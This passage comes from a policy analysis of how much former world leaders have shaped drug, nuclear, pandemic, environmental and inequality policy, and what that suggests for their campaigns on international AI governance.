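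Santos left office in August 2018 and later joined the Global Commission. Helen Clark became its chair in 2020. Three of the seven former national leaders among the active Elders have belonged to it (Santos, Clark and Zedillo). Of the three, only Santos had pressed the UN for a change of drug policy as a sitting president, so his career allows a rough comparison of the two roles. He helped obtain a special session within months of asking as president, and has signed reports as a commissioner.

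### The expert review

Colombia's next success came under another president, Gustavo Petro. In March 2025 its diplomats asked the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND), the Vienna body where governments set drug policy, to have independent experts review the drug control system. The CND agreed by 30 votes to 3, with 18 abstentions. Argentina, Russia and the United States voted against, according to *Historic vote initiates overdue review of UN drug control "machinery"* (2025) by the International Drug Policy Consortium, a network that campaigns for reform.

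Latin America Reports' *Can Colombia avert US drug de-certification?* (2025) put the number of supporters at 63. The CND has only 53 members, so that figure must include governments without a vote.

Colombia had never led a resolution there, according to TalkingDrugs' *A historic vote at the CND*. IDPC's *Vienna After Consensus* credits sustained Colombian diplomacy, which reassured other countries that Colombia was not trying to impose its policies on them. Even so, many countries would have preferred a weaker review. Former leaders had argued for reform for 16 years by then. Their arguments may have helped, but nothing shows that they won any of the 30 votes.

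The CND had also stopped deciding by consensus, which for decades had let any determined government block a proposal. The United States helped end that practice in 2024, when it put a resolution on overdoses to a vote over Russian and Chinese objections. A year later Colombia used the same method against the United States. *Global drug policy*, by the Washington research and advocacy group WOLA, describes the 2025 vote as part of this shift. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are still negotiating in a forum that requires consensus.

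Colombia risked losing aid by opposing Washington. Each year the American president decides whether drug-producing countries are cooperating on drug control, and can cut aid to those that are not. In September 2025 the United States found that Colombia had failed to cooperate, though it waived the main penalties. It cited the growth in coca cultivation and Petro's conduct, so the vote in Vienna may not have mattered.

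The experts' task is to recommend ways of "enhancing the implementation" of the existing treaties, according to *Commission on Narcotic Drugs establishes expert panel for 2029 global drug policy*, published by UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. This makes the review more limited than some of its supporters suggest. TalkingDrugs, for example, wrote that the resolution put prohibition itself under scrutiny. The mandate also covers countries' obligations under other international agreements, so the experts could still argue that some drug laws conflict with human rights.

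The panel has 19 members. The CND chose ten, the UN Secretary-General five, the board that monitors the drug treaties three and the World Health Organization one. The co-chairs are Allan Rock, a former Canadian health minister, and Natalie Morris-Sharma of Singapore. They serve as individuals, but Canada has legalised cannabis and Singapore executes drug traffickers, so the choice looks like an attempt to keep both liberal and strict countries involved.

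Progress has been slow but fairly steady. The CND endorsed the first experts in December 2025 and completed the panel in March 2026. Outsiders had until 15 November to send written contributions, according to IDPC's *The CND independent expert panel on drugs*. Governments are expected to discuss the recommendations in 2027, ECOSOC's *Commission on Narcotic Drugs* notes, and to hold the full review in 2029, 20 years after Cardoso, Gaviria and Zedillo published their first report.

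### The 2020 letter on nuclear weapons

In 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Unlike the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, it bans all its members from possessing nuclear weapons. It also bans them from helping or encouraging anyone else to possess or use these weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

On 21 September 2020, 56 former leaders and ministers from 20 NATO members, Japan and South Korea published an appeal to countries that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. In the *Open Letter in Support of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition* (2020), they asked their countries to reject any role for nuclear weapons in their defence and to join the treaty banning them. They argued that by relying on these weapons for protection, their countries were encouraging the belief that the weapons make people safer.

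Fifteen of the 56 had been heads of state or government, including Jean Chrétien of Canada, Yukio Hatoyama of Japan and Enrico Letta of Italy, who signed the AI red lines call five years later. The other 41 were mostly foreign and defence ministers. In 13 of the 22 countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Turkey, no former national leader signed. Willy Claes and Javier Solana, who had both run NATO, probably had the most relevant experience of the signatories.

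The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, handled the press for the letter. Its treaty coordinator, Tim Wright, said in ICAN's *56 former leaders* that he hoped the letter would start debates in parliaments and help shift national positions.

It does not seem to have changed many governments' positions. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) lists all 22 countries as opposed at the end of 2025, meaning they had voted against the treaty when it last came up at the UN. None had joined by November 2026, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). The only European members are Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See, none of which belongs to NATO.

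Countries that have not joined can observe the members' meetings, and four of the 22, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, did so in 2022. The Dutch did not attend the next meeting, in 2023, according to *Germany says 'nuclear-armed states' are subject to different 'standard' under international law*, in the newsletter spoileralerts. In March 2025 none of the 22 attended.

Norway is the best candidate for a government that the letter influenced. Six Norwegians signed it, including two former prime ministers. A year later, Jonas Gahr Støre's new government promised to attend a meeting of the treaty's parties as an observer, the first NATO member to do so, according to ICAN. But Norwegians were discussing the treaty well before the letter. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Review of the consequences for Norway of ratifying the Treaty* (2018) records that parliament asked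 for an official study of the consequences of joining in February 2018, and in a 2019 poll 78% of Norwegians wanted to join. The government also told the 2023 meeting that attending was "not a step towards signing nor ratifying", according to Norway's *2nd Meeting of State Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition*. It has since moved away from the treaty by joining a French initiative on nuclear deterrence, according to SDG News' *Norway Joins France's Nuclear Deterrence Initiative as Europe Reassesses Security Dependence*.

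The treaty has grown elsewhere and now has 75 members, with another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported that the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". All 22 governments still rely on nuclear deterrence.

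### Courage after leaving office

Both groups of former leaders told their successors to be brave. The drug commissioners wrote that politicians should have the courage to say publicly "what many of them acknowledge privately", and the nuclear signatories called for "courage and boldness". An obvious objection is that most of these former leaders showed little courage or boldness when they were in power.

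The record supports the objection fairly well. In May 1994 Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs for personal use. Gaviria, then president, opposed the ruling and issued a decree restricting drug use that month, but in 2009 he asked other governments to stop treating users as criminals. Solana led NATO in April 1999, when its members described strategic nuclear forces as the supreme guarantee of their security. Belgium hosted American nuclear weapons throughout the terms of Guy Verhofstadt and Yves Leterme, the two former Belgian prime ministers who signed the letter.

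Cardoso replied that a taboo made debate impossible because people treated any criticism of prohibition as support for crime. He thought somebody had to break the taboo and that former presidents were well placed to do it. Gaviria said much the same about the United States, where no politician wanted to look soft on crime. This explanation is honest, but it partly concedes the criticism, because urging a sitting president to be brave is not very useful if presidents cannot say these things and survive politically.

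The Global Commission pointed to pressure from the United States and the UN's drug control board, which it said had worked for 50 years to make every country adopt the same strict approach. The nuclear signatories likewise blamed their countries' position on "fear of upsetting our allies". One of them, Joschka Fischer, had suggested soon after becoming Germany's foreign minister in 1998 that NATO should promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Americans objected, and NATO kept its policy.

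Some of them could also say the facts had changed. Plan Colombia began six years after Gaviria left office, so he could not have learned from its results while president. The treaty banning nuclear weapons did not exist until 2017, when nearly all the people who signed the letter had left government, so they could not have joined it while in office, though they could have questioned nuclear deterrence earlier.

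The objection also doesn't apply to everyone. Santos called for a new drug policy while he was president and repeated the call in his Nobel lecture in December 2016. George Papandreou was still prime minister of Greece when he joined the Global Commission. Calderón is a borderline case, since he sent the army against the drug cartels in 2006 and joined the appeal to the UN only in his last months in office.

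This affects how persuasive former leaders are to current ones, not whether they are right. A president who says that his own policy failed may even be a better witness than a lifelong opponent, because the admission is against his own interest. But a sitting prime minister can reasonably think that the former leader kept the policy when he saw the same intelligence and faced the same allies, and changed his mind only because he no longer faces the consequences. Former leaders are more useful to that prime minister if they can make a new position less politically risky, as Gaviria and his colleagues may have done for Santos.

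Robinson and Santos mostly escape this charge on AI, because it was hardly a matter for presidents when they held office.

### Why only one campaign got a hearing

The prominence of the members and signatories does not explain the difference. Solana belonged to the Global Commission in 2011 and signed the nuclear letter in 2020. So did Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a former president of Poland, whom *The War on Drugs and HIV/AIDS* lists as a member of the commission.

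The two groups fared differently partly because they ended up asking for different things. Santos and his allies asked the UN to hold a meeting, and later Colombia asked it to appoint a panel. Governments that disliked reform could agree to both and still defend the treaties, as they did in 2016. The nuclear signatories asked for a change in national defence policy and did not propose a smaller step that a sympathetic minister could take first. Sending an observer turned out to be such a step. The drug reformers would probably have done just as badly if they had asked governments to leave the drug treaties.

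The drug reformers also had well-placed allies in office. The presidents of Colombia, Mexico and Guatemala had their own reasons to press for change because their countries were suffering from drug violence. Many sitting governments, including those of Austria, Mexico and South Africa, supported the nuclear ban too, and they were able to create a treaty without the nuclear-armed states. But the letter was aimed at the 22 governments that had stayed out, and none of their leaders took it up. Jens Stoltenberg, a former prime minister of Norway who was then running NATO, worked against the ban, arguing that autumn that it would not make the world safer.

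American policy was less of an obstacle on drugs than the reformers had expected. Voters in Colorado and Washington state legalised cannabis in November 2012, a month before the General Assembly agreed to the special session. Legalisation made it awkward for American diplomats to demand strict enforcement abroad, and in 2014 the State Department's senior drugs official said countries should have some flexibility in applying the treaties. By 2025 the United States was hostile to reform again, but it had only one vote in Vienna. On nuclear weapons its opposition hardly varied, and its allies could not outvote it because each had to decide whether to risk losing American protection.

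The former leaders and the governments disagree mainly about how much their countries would risk by joining the ban. The signatories wrote that neither the ban nor their countries' defence pacts would stop those countries from staying allied with a nuclear-armed state. Norway says joining would be incompatible with its NATO obligations, and Belgium has said the same, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Belgium*.

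The signatories have a good legal case. NATO's founding treaty does not mention nuclear weapons, and the Philippines has joined the ban while keeping its defence treaty with the United States. But the Philippines is not one of the countries that claim nuclear protection. To join, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey would have to remove the American nuclear weapons on their territory. In a discouraging precedent, the United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand in the 1980s after New Zealand refused to let in ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons. The former leaders' prediction that joining would be "uncontroversial" was too optimistic even in 2020.

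Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made European governments much keener on nuclear protection. The invasion only partly explains the letter's failure, since none of the 22 countries had moved to join the treaty in the 17 months before it.

AI is not yet tied to military alliances in this way. Norway, Germany and Canada depend on the United States for their defence, but their leaders signed the September 2026 call on AI even though the United States did not. They might find it harder to sign such a call if their armed forces came to rely on American AI models. At the Vatican, Santos and others called for a treaty on AI in nuclear command. That treaty would face the problem of alliances immediately, because it concerns the weapons that protect these countries now.

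## The pandemic panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf

Governments asked for advice on pandemics, whereas the drug and nuclear campaigners had to persuade them to listen. In May 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), meeting as the World Health Assembly, called for an independent review of the world's response to COVID-19. Australia had pressed for a review. According to a statement by two of its ministers, Payne and Hunt's *Independent evaluation into COVID-19* (2020), the resolution had a record 145 co-sponsors.

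In July 2020, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, chose two former leaders, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, to run the pandemic panel. Both are now members of The Elders. They knew the panel's subject better than most former leaders know AI. Johnson Sirleaf was president of Liberia when Ebola struck in 2014, and Clark ran the UN Development Programme for eight years after serving as prime minister of New Zealand.

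### How the inquiry worked

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response had to establish how the virus spread, examine how governments and international bodies responded, and recommend changes. The inquiry covered WHO's conduct, so Tedros was choosing the people who would judge his agency. Inquirer News' *WHO chief taps ex-leaders to head COVID-19 response panel* (2020) reported that he did so while the United States was preparing to leave WHO over its early handling of the virus.

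The panel had some safeguards. Tedros said he had consulted member states and experts about the chairs, according to GNA's *Former Liberian president to co-chair evaluation of global COVID-19 response*. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf then picked the other 11 members, set the terms of reference and recruited their own staff. Ernesto Zedillo was the only other former national leader. Most of the rest were doctors, health officials or former ministers, including Joanne Liu, who had led Médecins Sans Frontières during the Ebola epidemic, and Zhong Nanshan, China's best-known respiratory specialist.

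The Independent Panel's main report, *COVID-19* (2021), names a secretariat of 15 people. The panel sent WHO requests for information through a special repository, interviewed officials, held 15 expert round tables and received more than 90 written submissions. It thanked George Gao, then head of China's disease control agency, and Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, among others, for taking part. A campaign group would have struggled to get either of them to take part. But the panel had no power to demand documents or testimony, so it depended on what governments and WHO were willing to provide.

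The panel also had a firm timetable. It began work in September 2020, reported to WHO's governing bodies in October, November and January, and published its findings on 12 May 2021, in time for that month's World Health Assembly.

The panel concluded that too much time had passed between the first reports of unexplained pneumonia in December 2019 and WHO's declaration of an international emergency at the end of January. The Independent Panel's *Expert independent panel calls for urgent reform of pandemic prevention and response* (2021) describes February 2020 as "a lost month" because many countries could have acted and did not.

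### What the panel asked for and what it got

The panel's most ambitious proposal was a Global Health Threats Council, which would keep leaders interested in pandemics between emergencies, publish reports on who was falling short and decide how to distribute a new fund. It would have 21 members, mostly sitting presidents and prime ministers, with a few seats for companies, civil society and prominent individuals. Any president or prime minister who left office, as Clark and Johnson Sirleaf had, would lose the seat to another government representative.

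The panel named who should act on each recommendation and set deadlines for most, so the results are unusually easy to check. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf have tracked many of the recommendations in later reports, including *No Time to Gamble* (2024) and *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025).

| Recommendation, May 2021 | Deadline | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A council of heads of state and government on health threats | End of 2021 | Dropped. The chairs now ask for a looser group of leaders |
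| A pandemic convention | Within six months | Weaker and late. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it is not in force |
| A UN special session where leaders commit to the reforms | End of 2021 | Weaker and late. Leaders met in September 2023 and set few targets |
| A fund raising $5–10 billion a year, able to release $50–100 billion in an emergency | End of 2021 | Weaker. The Pandemic Fund, created in 2022, had received $2.25 billion in total by August 2025 |
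| Members' fees to cover two thirds of WHO's core budget | May 2022 | Weaker. Governments agreed to aim for half by about 2030 |
| A single seven-year term for WHO's head | May 2022 | Dropped. The chairs were still asking for a single term in 2024 |
| Power for WHO to publish outbreak news without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice | May 2021 | Dropped. Governments amended the health regulations in other ways |
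| An emergencies committee on WHO's executive board | May 2022 | Adopted on time |
| Regular peer reviews of every country's preparedness | End of 2021 | Weaker. WHO has tried them in some countries, but not at scale |
| At least one billion vaccine doses for poorer countries | 1 September 2021 | Late. COVAX, the international vaccine programme, delivered its billionth dose in January 2022 |

Only one of these ten proposals was adopted more or less as the panel wanted, and it was among the least demanding. Governments most resisted proposals that would have given someone else power over them. The amended health regulations, which took effect in September 2025, require each country to have a national authority to implement them, but inspectors still need a country's permission to enter.

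Raising money was nearly as difficult. The Pandemic Fund has raised an average of roughly $750 million a year, about 15% of the minimum the panel asked for.

World Politics Review pointed out within about a week of the report's publication that the panel had no strategy for achieving its reforms and no way to make states comply with them. The panel was relying on the council to supply political pressure for the other reforms. Governments did not create it, so those reforms lost their main source of support.

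The panel was also too confident in its recommendations as a whole. It wrote that they would have stopped the COVID-19 pandemic if they had been in place. Some probably would have helped, especially faster investigation. But many governments did little in February 2020 after WHO had raised the alarm, and an earlier warning does little good if governments don't act on it.

### The long road to the Pandemic Agreement

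The idea of a pandemic treaty came from outside the panel. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed one in November 2020. In March 2021, about six weeks before the panel reported, national leaders from every region joined him and Tedros in publicly calling for one. In *No Time to Gamble*, Clark and Johnson Sirleaf credit the idea to a group of 27 leaders led by the European Union.

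Governments agreed in December 2021 to start negotiating a pandemic agreement and missed their first deadline, in May 2024. On 19 May 2025, a committee of the World Health Assembly approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but no country can ratify it yet.

The United States took no part in the vote. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from WHO and ended American participation in the treaty talks. The withdrawal took effect a year later. According to Johnson Sirleaf and Clark, the announcement of the withdrawal contributed to a 21% cut in WHO's budget for 2026 and 2027. The other governments finished the main text without the United States, which is somewhat encouraging for advocates of an AI treaty. However, a pandemic treaty,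 like the landmine treaty, depends less on American participation than an AI treaty would.

An annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing is still unfinished. A country that discovers a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and companies that use them would share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their pandemic production available to WHO, at least half of it free.

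Poorer countries want firm guarantees because COVID-19 vaccines were not shared fairly. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf cite a study estimating that fair sharing would have saved 1.3 million lives in low- and middle-income countries. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly African countries and their allies, proposed draft contracts for manufacturers, according to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026). Negotiators still disagree about whether the annex should contain full contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to use when it later negotiates with each company.

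African governments and the European Union have proposed rival designs. Both include legally binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. They differ on who should hold the samples and data, the conditions for using them, and when a company's duty to share begins. A company could profit from the data and owe nothing if that duty starts too late, and conditions that are too strict could delay scientists during an outbreak.

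Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. Talks in September narrowed their differences but produced no agreement, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. In November Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership of the annex negotiations, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). At the end of that month's session, governments repeated their aim to have the annex ready for May 2027, WHO announced in *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

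The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, which the chairs want governments to complete within two years of adopting the annex. Even on that schedule, it might not take effect until 2029, eight years after the panel asked for a convention within six months.

### How much credit the panel deserves

Negotiations would very probably have happened without the panel, since sitting leaders were already promoting a treaty. The panel may have helped a little by endorsing the idea just before the Assembly met, and by specifying a legal route under WHO's constitution that governments eventually used. One of its members, Precious Matsoso, a former head of South Africa's health department, went on to co-chair the treaty negotiations. She brought eight months of evidence from the panel, although her long experience at WHO probably mattered more.

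The panel shares the credit for several other results. A G20 panel also proposed a large pandemic fund in 2021. A group of governments was working on WHO's fees before Clark and Johnson Sirleaf reported, and Austria pushed for the emergencies committee. Governments dropped the council, the proposal most closely identified with the panel.

The panel's factual work is a more certain achievement. It published a detailed chronology of the pandemic's first months and a set of background papers at a time when governments were blaming one another. António Guterres said in September 2021 that the panel's recommendations "must be a starting point for urgent reforms", though he could not carry out those reforms himself. The panel still displays his remark on its website.

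### The chairs' own verdict

In November 2021, Clark and Johnson Sirleaf called progress against COVID-19 "uneven", according to Global Issues' *Current system will not protect us from the next pandemic* (2021). Six months later, Clark told reporters that the world had "the very same tools and the same system" as in December 2019, according to Cyprus Mail's *World in no better place to fight pandemics than before Covid* (2022).

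In 2024 Clark and Johnson Sirleaf described their recommendations as "a package only partly opened" and rated political leadership "code red". They were more positive in 2025 about the Pandemic Agreement and the new health regulations, but still thought the world was dangerously underprepared.

These judgements come from advocates, and negative findings help them justify another report. They are still more useful than many campaigns' self-assessments, because the chairs list what they asked for and admit when they did not get it.

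Clark and Johnson Sirleaf signed *No Time to Gamble* as "former" co-chairs, since they had already delivered the report that the Assembly ordered. The panel has continued with money from the Skoll Foundation and earlier support from the Gates Foundation, Open Society Foundations and others, and it now works much like a campaign. In September 2025 the chairs set out six requests for a UN meeting a year later, including a group of leaders to champion pandemic preparedness, a financing review and a single body to monitor how ready countries are. The Independent Panel's *A World Safer* returned to the monitoring proposal in May 2026.

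The panel and The Elders also helped convene the Friends of the High-Level Meeting, a coalition that wanted measurable commitments. In October 2026 the General Assembly adopted a declaration by 153 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. The coalition welcomed it but said it contained few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments, according to allAfrica's *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration* (2026). Governments recognised a $15 billion annual gap in preparedness funding and agreed to review progress in about two years. Clark said action was "still too slow and not concrete or ambitious enough".

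### What the mandate added

Comparing the panel's influence before and after it lost its mandate in May 2021 is not a fair test of whether the mandate mattered, because by 2026 voters had lost interest in COVID-19, aid budgets were shrinking and the United States had left WHO. Governments also ignored the panel's boldest ideas even when they had just commissioned its work.

The mandate did make a difference earlier in the process. It gave Clark and Johnson Sirleaf a staff, a reason for officials to talk to them and a place on the agenda of every major WHO meeting for eight months. The Elders had none of this when they called for an AI safety agency in 2023, and no government had to respond. But WHO's members had to receive the panel's report and decide what to do next, even if they chose to do very little.

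The mandate also let the chairs criticise governments without seeming to intrude, because health ministers who had co-sponsored the resolution creating the panel could not easily complain of interference.

### An inquiry into AI incidents

Neither the former leaders nor the sitting ones have made a similar inquiry for AI one of their main requests. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call and the UN's advisory body on AI both suggested ways to handle incidents, but neither proposed a temporary panel to investigate a particular case, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Someone may have suggested one less prominently, but there is no sign that a government has taken up the idea.

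A similar inquiry into AI would be much easier to create than an AI agency. The General Assembly could request one by majority vote, without a treaty or American consent, and the Secretary-General could appoint the chairs. A former leader might chair it well if specialists did the technical work, as doctors did on the pandemic panel.

Evidence would be harder to get after an AI incident than it was for the COVID-19 inquiry. WHO answers to the governments that ordered that inquiry, so it had good reason to cooperate. After an AI incident, a private company holds most of the logs, test results and internal messages. If an inquiry had no more legal power than Clark and Johnson Sirleaf had, it would see only what the company chose to release, unless its government ordered the company to hand over the rest.

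## What research says about when former leaders succeed

Most research on former leaders and independent commissions is case history, and participants wrote much of it. It contains sensible advice on how to run a campaign or commission, but much weaker evidence on whether a former president's involvement made any difference, because researchers cannot observe how the same campaign would have gone without one.

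### The case histories

Andrew Cooper's *Diplomatic Afterlives* (2014) follows Jimmy Carter, Bill Clinton, Mikhail Gorbachev, Tony Blair and Nelson Mandela after they left office, and has a chapter on less famous leaders who work in groups. Earlier leaders mostly gave advice, defended their record or made money. According to Minas's *Book Review* (2015), Cooper argues that Carter pioneered another role, combining a former president's access with a campaigner's methods, and that Clinton built a large organisation around it.

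In 2009 Clinton flew to North Korea and secured the release of two American journalists. Former leaders rarely get a clearer result, but he was asking one government to free two people, and the government got a visit from a former American president in return. An AI treaty would need many governments to accept limits on themselves.

Cooper picked unusually famous and active people, so his book can't show how often this kind of work succeeds. He called The Elders a "serious advance" but acknowledged that the group had no "defining moment" when it visibly made the difference in a crisis. Minas replied that the same is true of most diplomacy between states. That is fair, since a crisis that diplomats prevent leaves little to see, but a group that had achieved nothing could use the same defence. The Elders still have no defining moment on AI.

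The work of commissions is easier to trace because they publish recommendations that outsiders can check. *International Commissions and the Power of Ideas* (Thakur, Cooper and English, 2005) collects studies of individual commissions on subjects from nuclear weapons to dams. According to a review in *Policy Options*, the contributors believed that commissions seldom affect policy immediately or directly. One contributor, Edward Luck, a former head of the United Nations Association of the USA, thought commissions had changed how people think about global problems more than they had changed specific decisions.

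The book has an obvious bias, though. The UN's own university published it, and Richard Goldstone co-wrote the chapter assessing the commission on Kosovo, which he had chaired.

*Commission Diplomacy* (Evans, 2013) gives the fullest account of why some commissions succeed. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, set up one commission, co-chaired two and sat on three others. He counts four kinds of success: changing a decision, changing the terms of a debate, drawing attention to a neglected problem and adding to knowledge. He found fewer decisions he could trace directly to a commission than one might expect. He points out that even when governments do what a commission recommended, they rarely say why.

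Evans also concluded that a famous chair is neither necessary nor sufficient for a commission to succeed, and his list of 36 commissions supports this. People who had already led a country chaired or co-chaired about 15 of them, and Ernesto Zedillo led five. Yet several of the commissions Evans considers most successful had chairs who had never led a country, including Lakhdar Brahimi's panel on UN peacekeeping in 2000. Zedillo's commission on "global public goods" had little or no visible effect. Evans, who was a member, blames the vague task that France and Sweden had set it.

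Evans is candid about that failure, but many of his examples of good practice come from commissions he ran. He is proudest of the 2001 commission behind the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Soon after the UN Security Council used the idea to authorise force in Libya, he warned that this might prove to be a high point. It probably was, since the Council could not agree on similar action in Syria.

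Later work relies on the same few people. Buitelaar and Ponzio, in *Mobilizing Smart Coalitions*, take their count of commissions from Evans and quote Thakur on how much influence commissions have had. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. Baturo and Mikhaylov did use statistics, but they measured former leaders' business careers, not their influence on governments.

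### The Brundtland Commission

Almost everyone cites the World Commission on Environment and Development as an example of success. The UN General Assembly called for it in December 1983, and the Secretary-General chose Gro Harlem Brundtland as chair. She had been prime minister of Norway for eight months in 1981 and was leading the opposition at the time of her appointment.

The commissioners held public hearings around the world for nearly three years and collected more than 500 submissions. In their 1987 report, *Our Common Future*, they argued for "sustainable development", which means meeting people's needs today without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. Conservationists had used the phrase as early as 1980, but the commission made it famous.

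The idea of sustainable development solved a diplomatic problem. Many poorer countries suspected that environmental rules would keep them poor, and many environmentalists blamed economic growth for environmental damage. Both sides could support sustainable development, partly because each could decide for itself what the phrase meant. Heather Smith, quoted in Policy Options, wrote that the phrase's popularity had not fundamentally altered the state of the world, though she still thought the idea had power.

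The commissioners also proposed an international conference to follow up on their report. The General Assembly agreed in 1989 to hold one, and more than 100 heads of state and government attended it in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. There, governments began signing treaties on climate change and biodiversity and adopted Agenda 21, a non-binding plan.

Evans writes that the commission led directly to the Rio conference, which seems about right. He also says it helped bring about the agreement to protect the ozone layer, which is too generous. Governments had been working on the problem for years and adopted that agreement in September 1987, only months after the commission's report. The UN climate panel's first assessment, in 1990, probably contributed at least as much to the climate treaty as the commission did.

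The commission was also lucky in its timing. While it was at work, a gas leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the Chernobyl reactor exploded and drought struck the Sahel. Cold War tensions were easing as well. Willy Brandt and Olof Palme had led commissions on development and disarmament a few years earlier, when relations between the superpowers were much worse, and governments did little in response to either commission at the time.

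Above all, Brundtland was a sitting prime minister for part of the work that is the standard example of what a former leader can achieve. She returned to office in May 1986, before the commission had finished, and was also prime minister during the Rio conference. She could therefore promote her own report to other leaders as an equal and instruct Norway's diplomats to support it.

### Can endorsements change public opinion?

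Experiments can avoid some of the problems with case histories. Researchers can show an endorsement to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's answers with those of people who didn't see it.

In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg surveyed almost 10,000 people in three countries about five international organisations, and showed them praise or criticism from different sources. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed people's views of an organisation more than messages from the organisation itself, and criticism had more effect than praise.

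The experiment is only indirectly relevant to Mary Robinson or Juan Manuel Santos, because its sources did not include former leaders and its questions were about existing organisations, not a proposed AI treaty. If the results do carry over, an independent group like The Elders might be more persuasive than the UN speaking on its own behalf, but an attack by a government could easily outweigh the group's support.

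Public opinion may not be the main obstacle. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll already wanted limits on superintelligence, and Norway stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty although most Norwegians wanted to join. A better experiment would send matched groups of officials the same proposal, with or without former presidents' names, and compare how many agree to meet. That would at least measure access, which The Elders consider their main asset.

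### The inequality panel

Former leaders' current campaign for the UN to create an International Panel on Inequality is a useful comparison with AI. The panel would assess evidence for governments, as the UN's climate panel does. On 16 September 2026, 38 former leaders asked sitting leaders to support it, according to Club de Madrid. AFP's *Ex-líderes mundiais pedem apoio à criação de painel para enfrentar a desigualdade* (2026) gives the number as 37, including Olaf Scholz of Germany and Jean-Pierre Raffarin of France.

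They argued that the gap between rich and poor had become a threat to democracy, citing research that found the most unequal countries were seven times as likely to suffer democratic decline. They asked for support for the panel and attendance at a meeting about it in New York the following week.

The order of events matters here:

- **2025.** South Africa, as chair of the G20, commissioned a report on inequality from a committee led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The committee recommended the panel, and President Cyril Ramaphosa backed it.
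- **Late 2025.** Thirty-three former leaders and Graça Machel endorsed the recommendation in Club de Madrid's *Former Leaders Urge IPI Letter* (2025). Economists, including Nobel laureates, made the same request, according to Associated Press' *Top economists call on world leaders to set up an international panel* (2025).
- **February 2026.** The African Union endorsed the panel, allAfrica's *The Global Panel On Inequality Needs African Evidence* (2026) notes.
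- **March 2026.** The panel's founding committee met for the first time, as UNOG Newsroom's *International Panel on Inequality (IPI), Founding Committee first meeting* (2026) records.
- **16 September 2026.** The former leaders published their second appeal.
- **23 September 2026.** Brazil, Norway, South Africa and Spain hosted the New York meeting with Stiglitz. They wanted a General Assembly resolution to support the panel, according to the United Nations' *Addressing the Global Inequality Crisis* (2026).
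- **14 October 2026.** Barbados joined. Norway's development minister said 15 countries had signed up, and supporters hoped for a resolution before the next summer, reported Wee (2026), in *Barbados joins push for global panel to tackle inequality*.

The General Assembly does not appear to have voted on the panel yet. The campaign is going well so far, but the former leaders joined governments that were already working toward a panel. South Africa supported it before either letter, and the New York meeting was already scheduled when the second letter came out. Barbados may have joined because of the letter, but its prime minister, Mia Mottley, also attended the New York meeting, where she thanked the four host governments, according to UN News' *Could a New Global Panel Defuse Inequality's 'Ticking Time Bomb'?* (2026). Club de Madrid's website describes growing momentum behind a panel "championed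 by Club de Madrid Members". The members did champion it, but so did Stiglitz, many economists and several governments with votes at the UN.

Santos, Brundtland, Helen Clark and Elbegdorj Tsakhia all signed the 2025 letter and, a few months later, the London declaration on AI. The inequality panel seems to have got further than most of their AI requests because it had a named institution, a government willing to propose it and an obvious next step in the General Assembly. It is also a modest request. Governments have already created a scientific panel for AI, and the harder demands are for rules and inspections. If the UN creates the inequality panel in 2027, that will be only weak evidence that the same people can help bring about a binding AI treaty.

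### Five conditions for success

The case histories suggest that former leaders succeed when they have an official mandate, good timing, a specific request and allies in office, and when they follow up persistently. The table applies these five conditions to Brundtland's commission, the inequality panel and The Elders' work on AI.

| Condition | Brundtland Commission | Inequality panel | AI campaign |
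| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official mandate | Yes, from the UN | Partly. South Africa commissioned the report, but nobody commissioned the letters | No. No government asked The Elders for advice on AI |
| Timing | Very good, after Bhopal and Chernobyl and as the Cold War eased | Good. Brazil and South Africa, both supporters, chaired the G20 in 2024 and 2025 | Better since the July 2026 incidents, but the United States rejects global control of AI |
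| Specific request | Yes, a UN conference | Yes, a UN resolution creating a panel | Yes in 2023. Mostly vaguer since, except on weapons |
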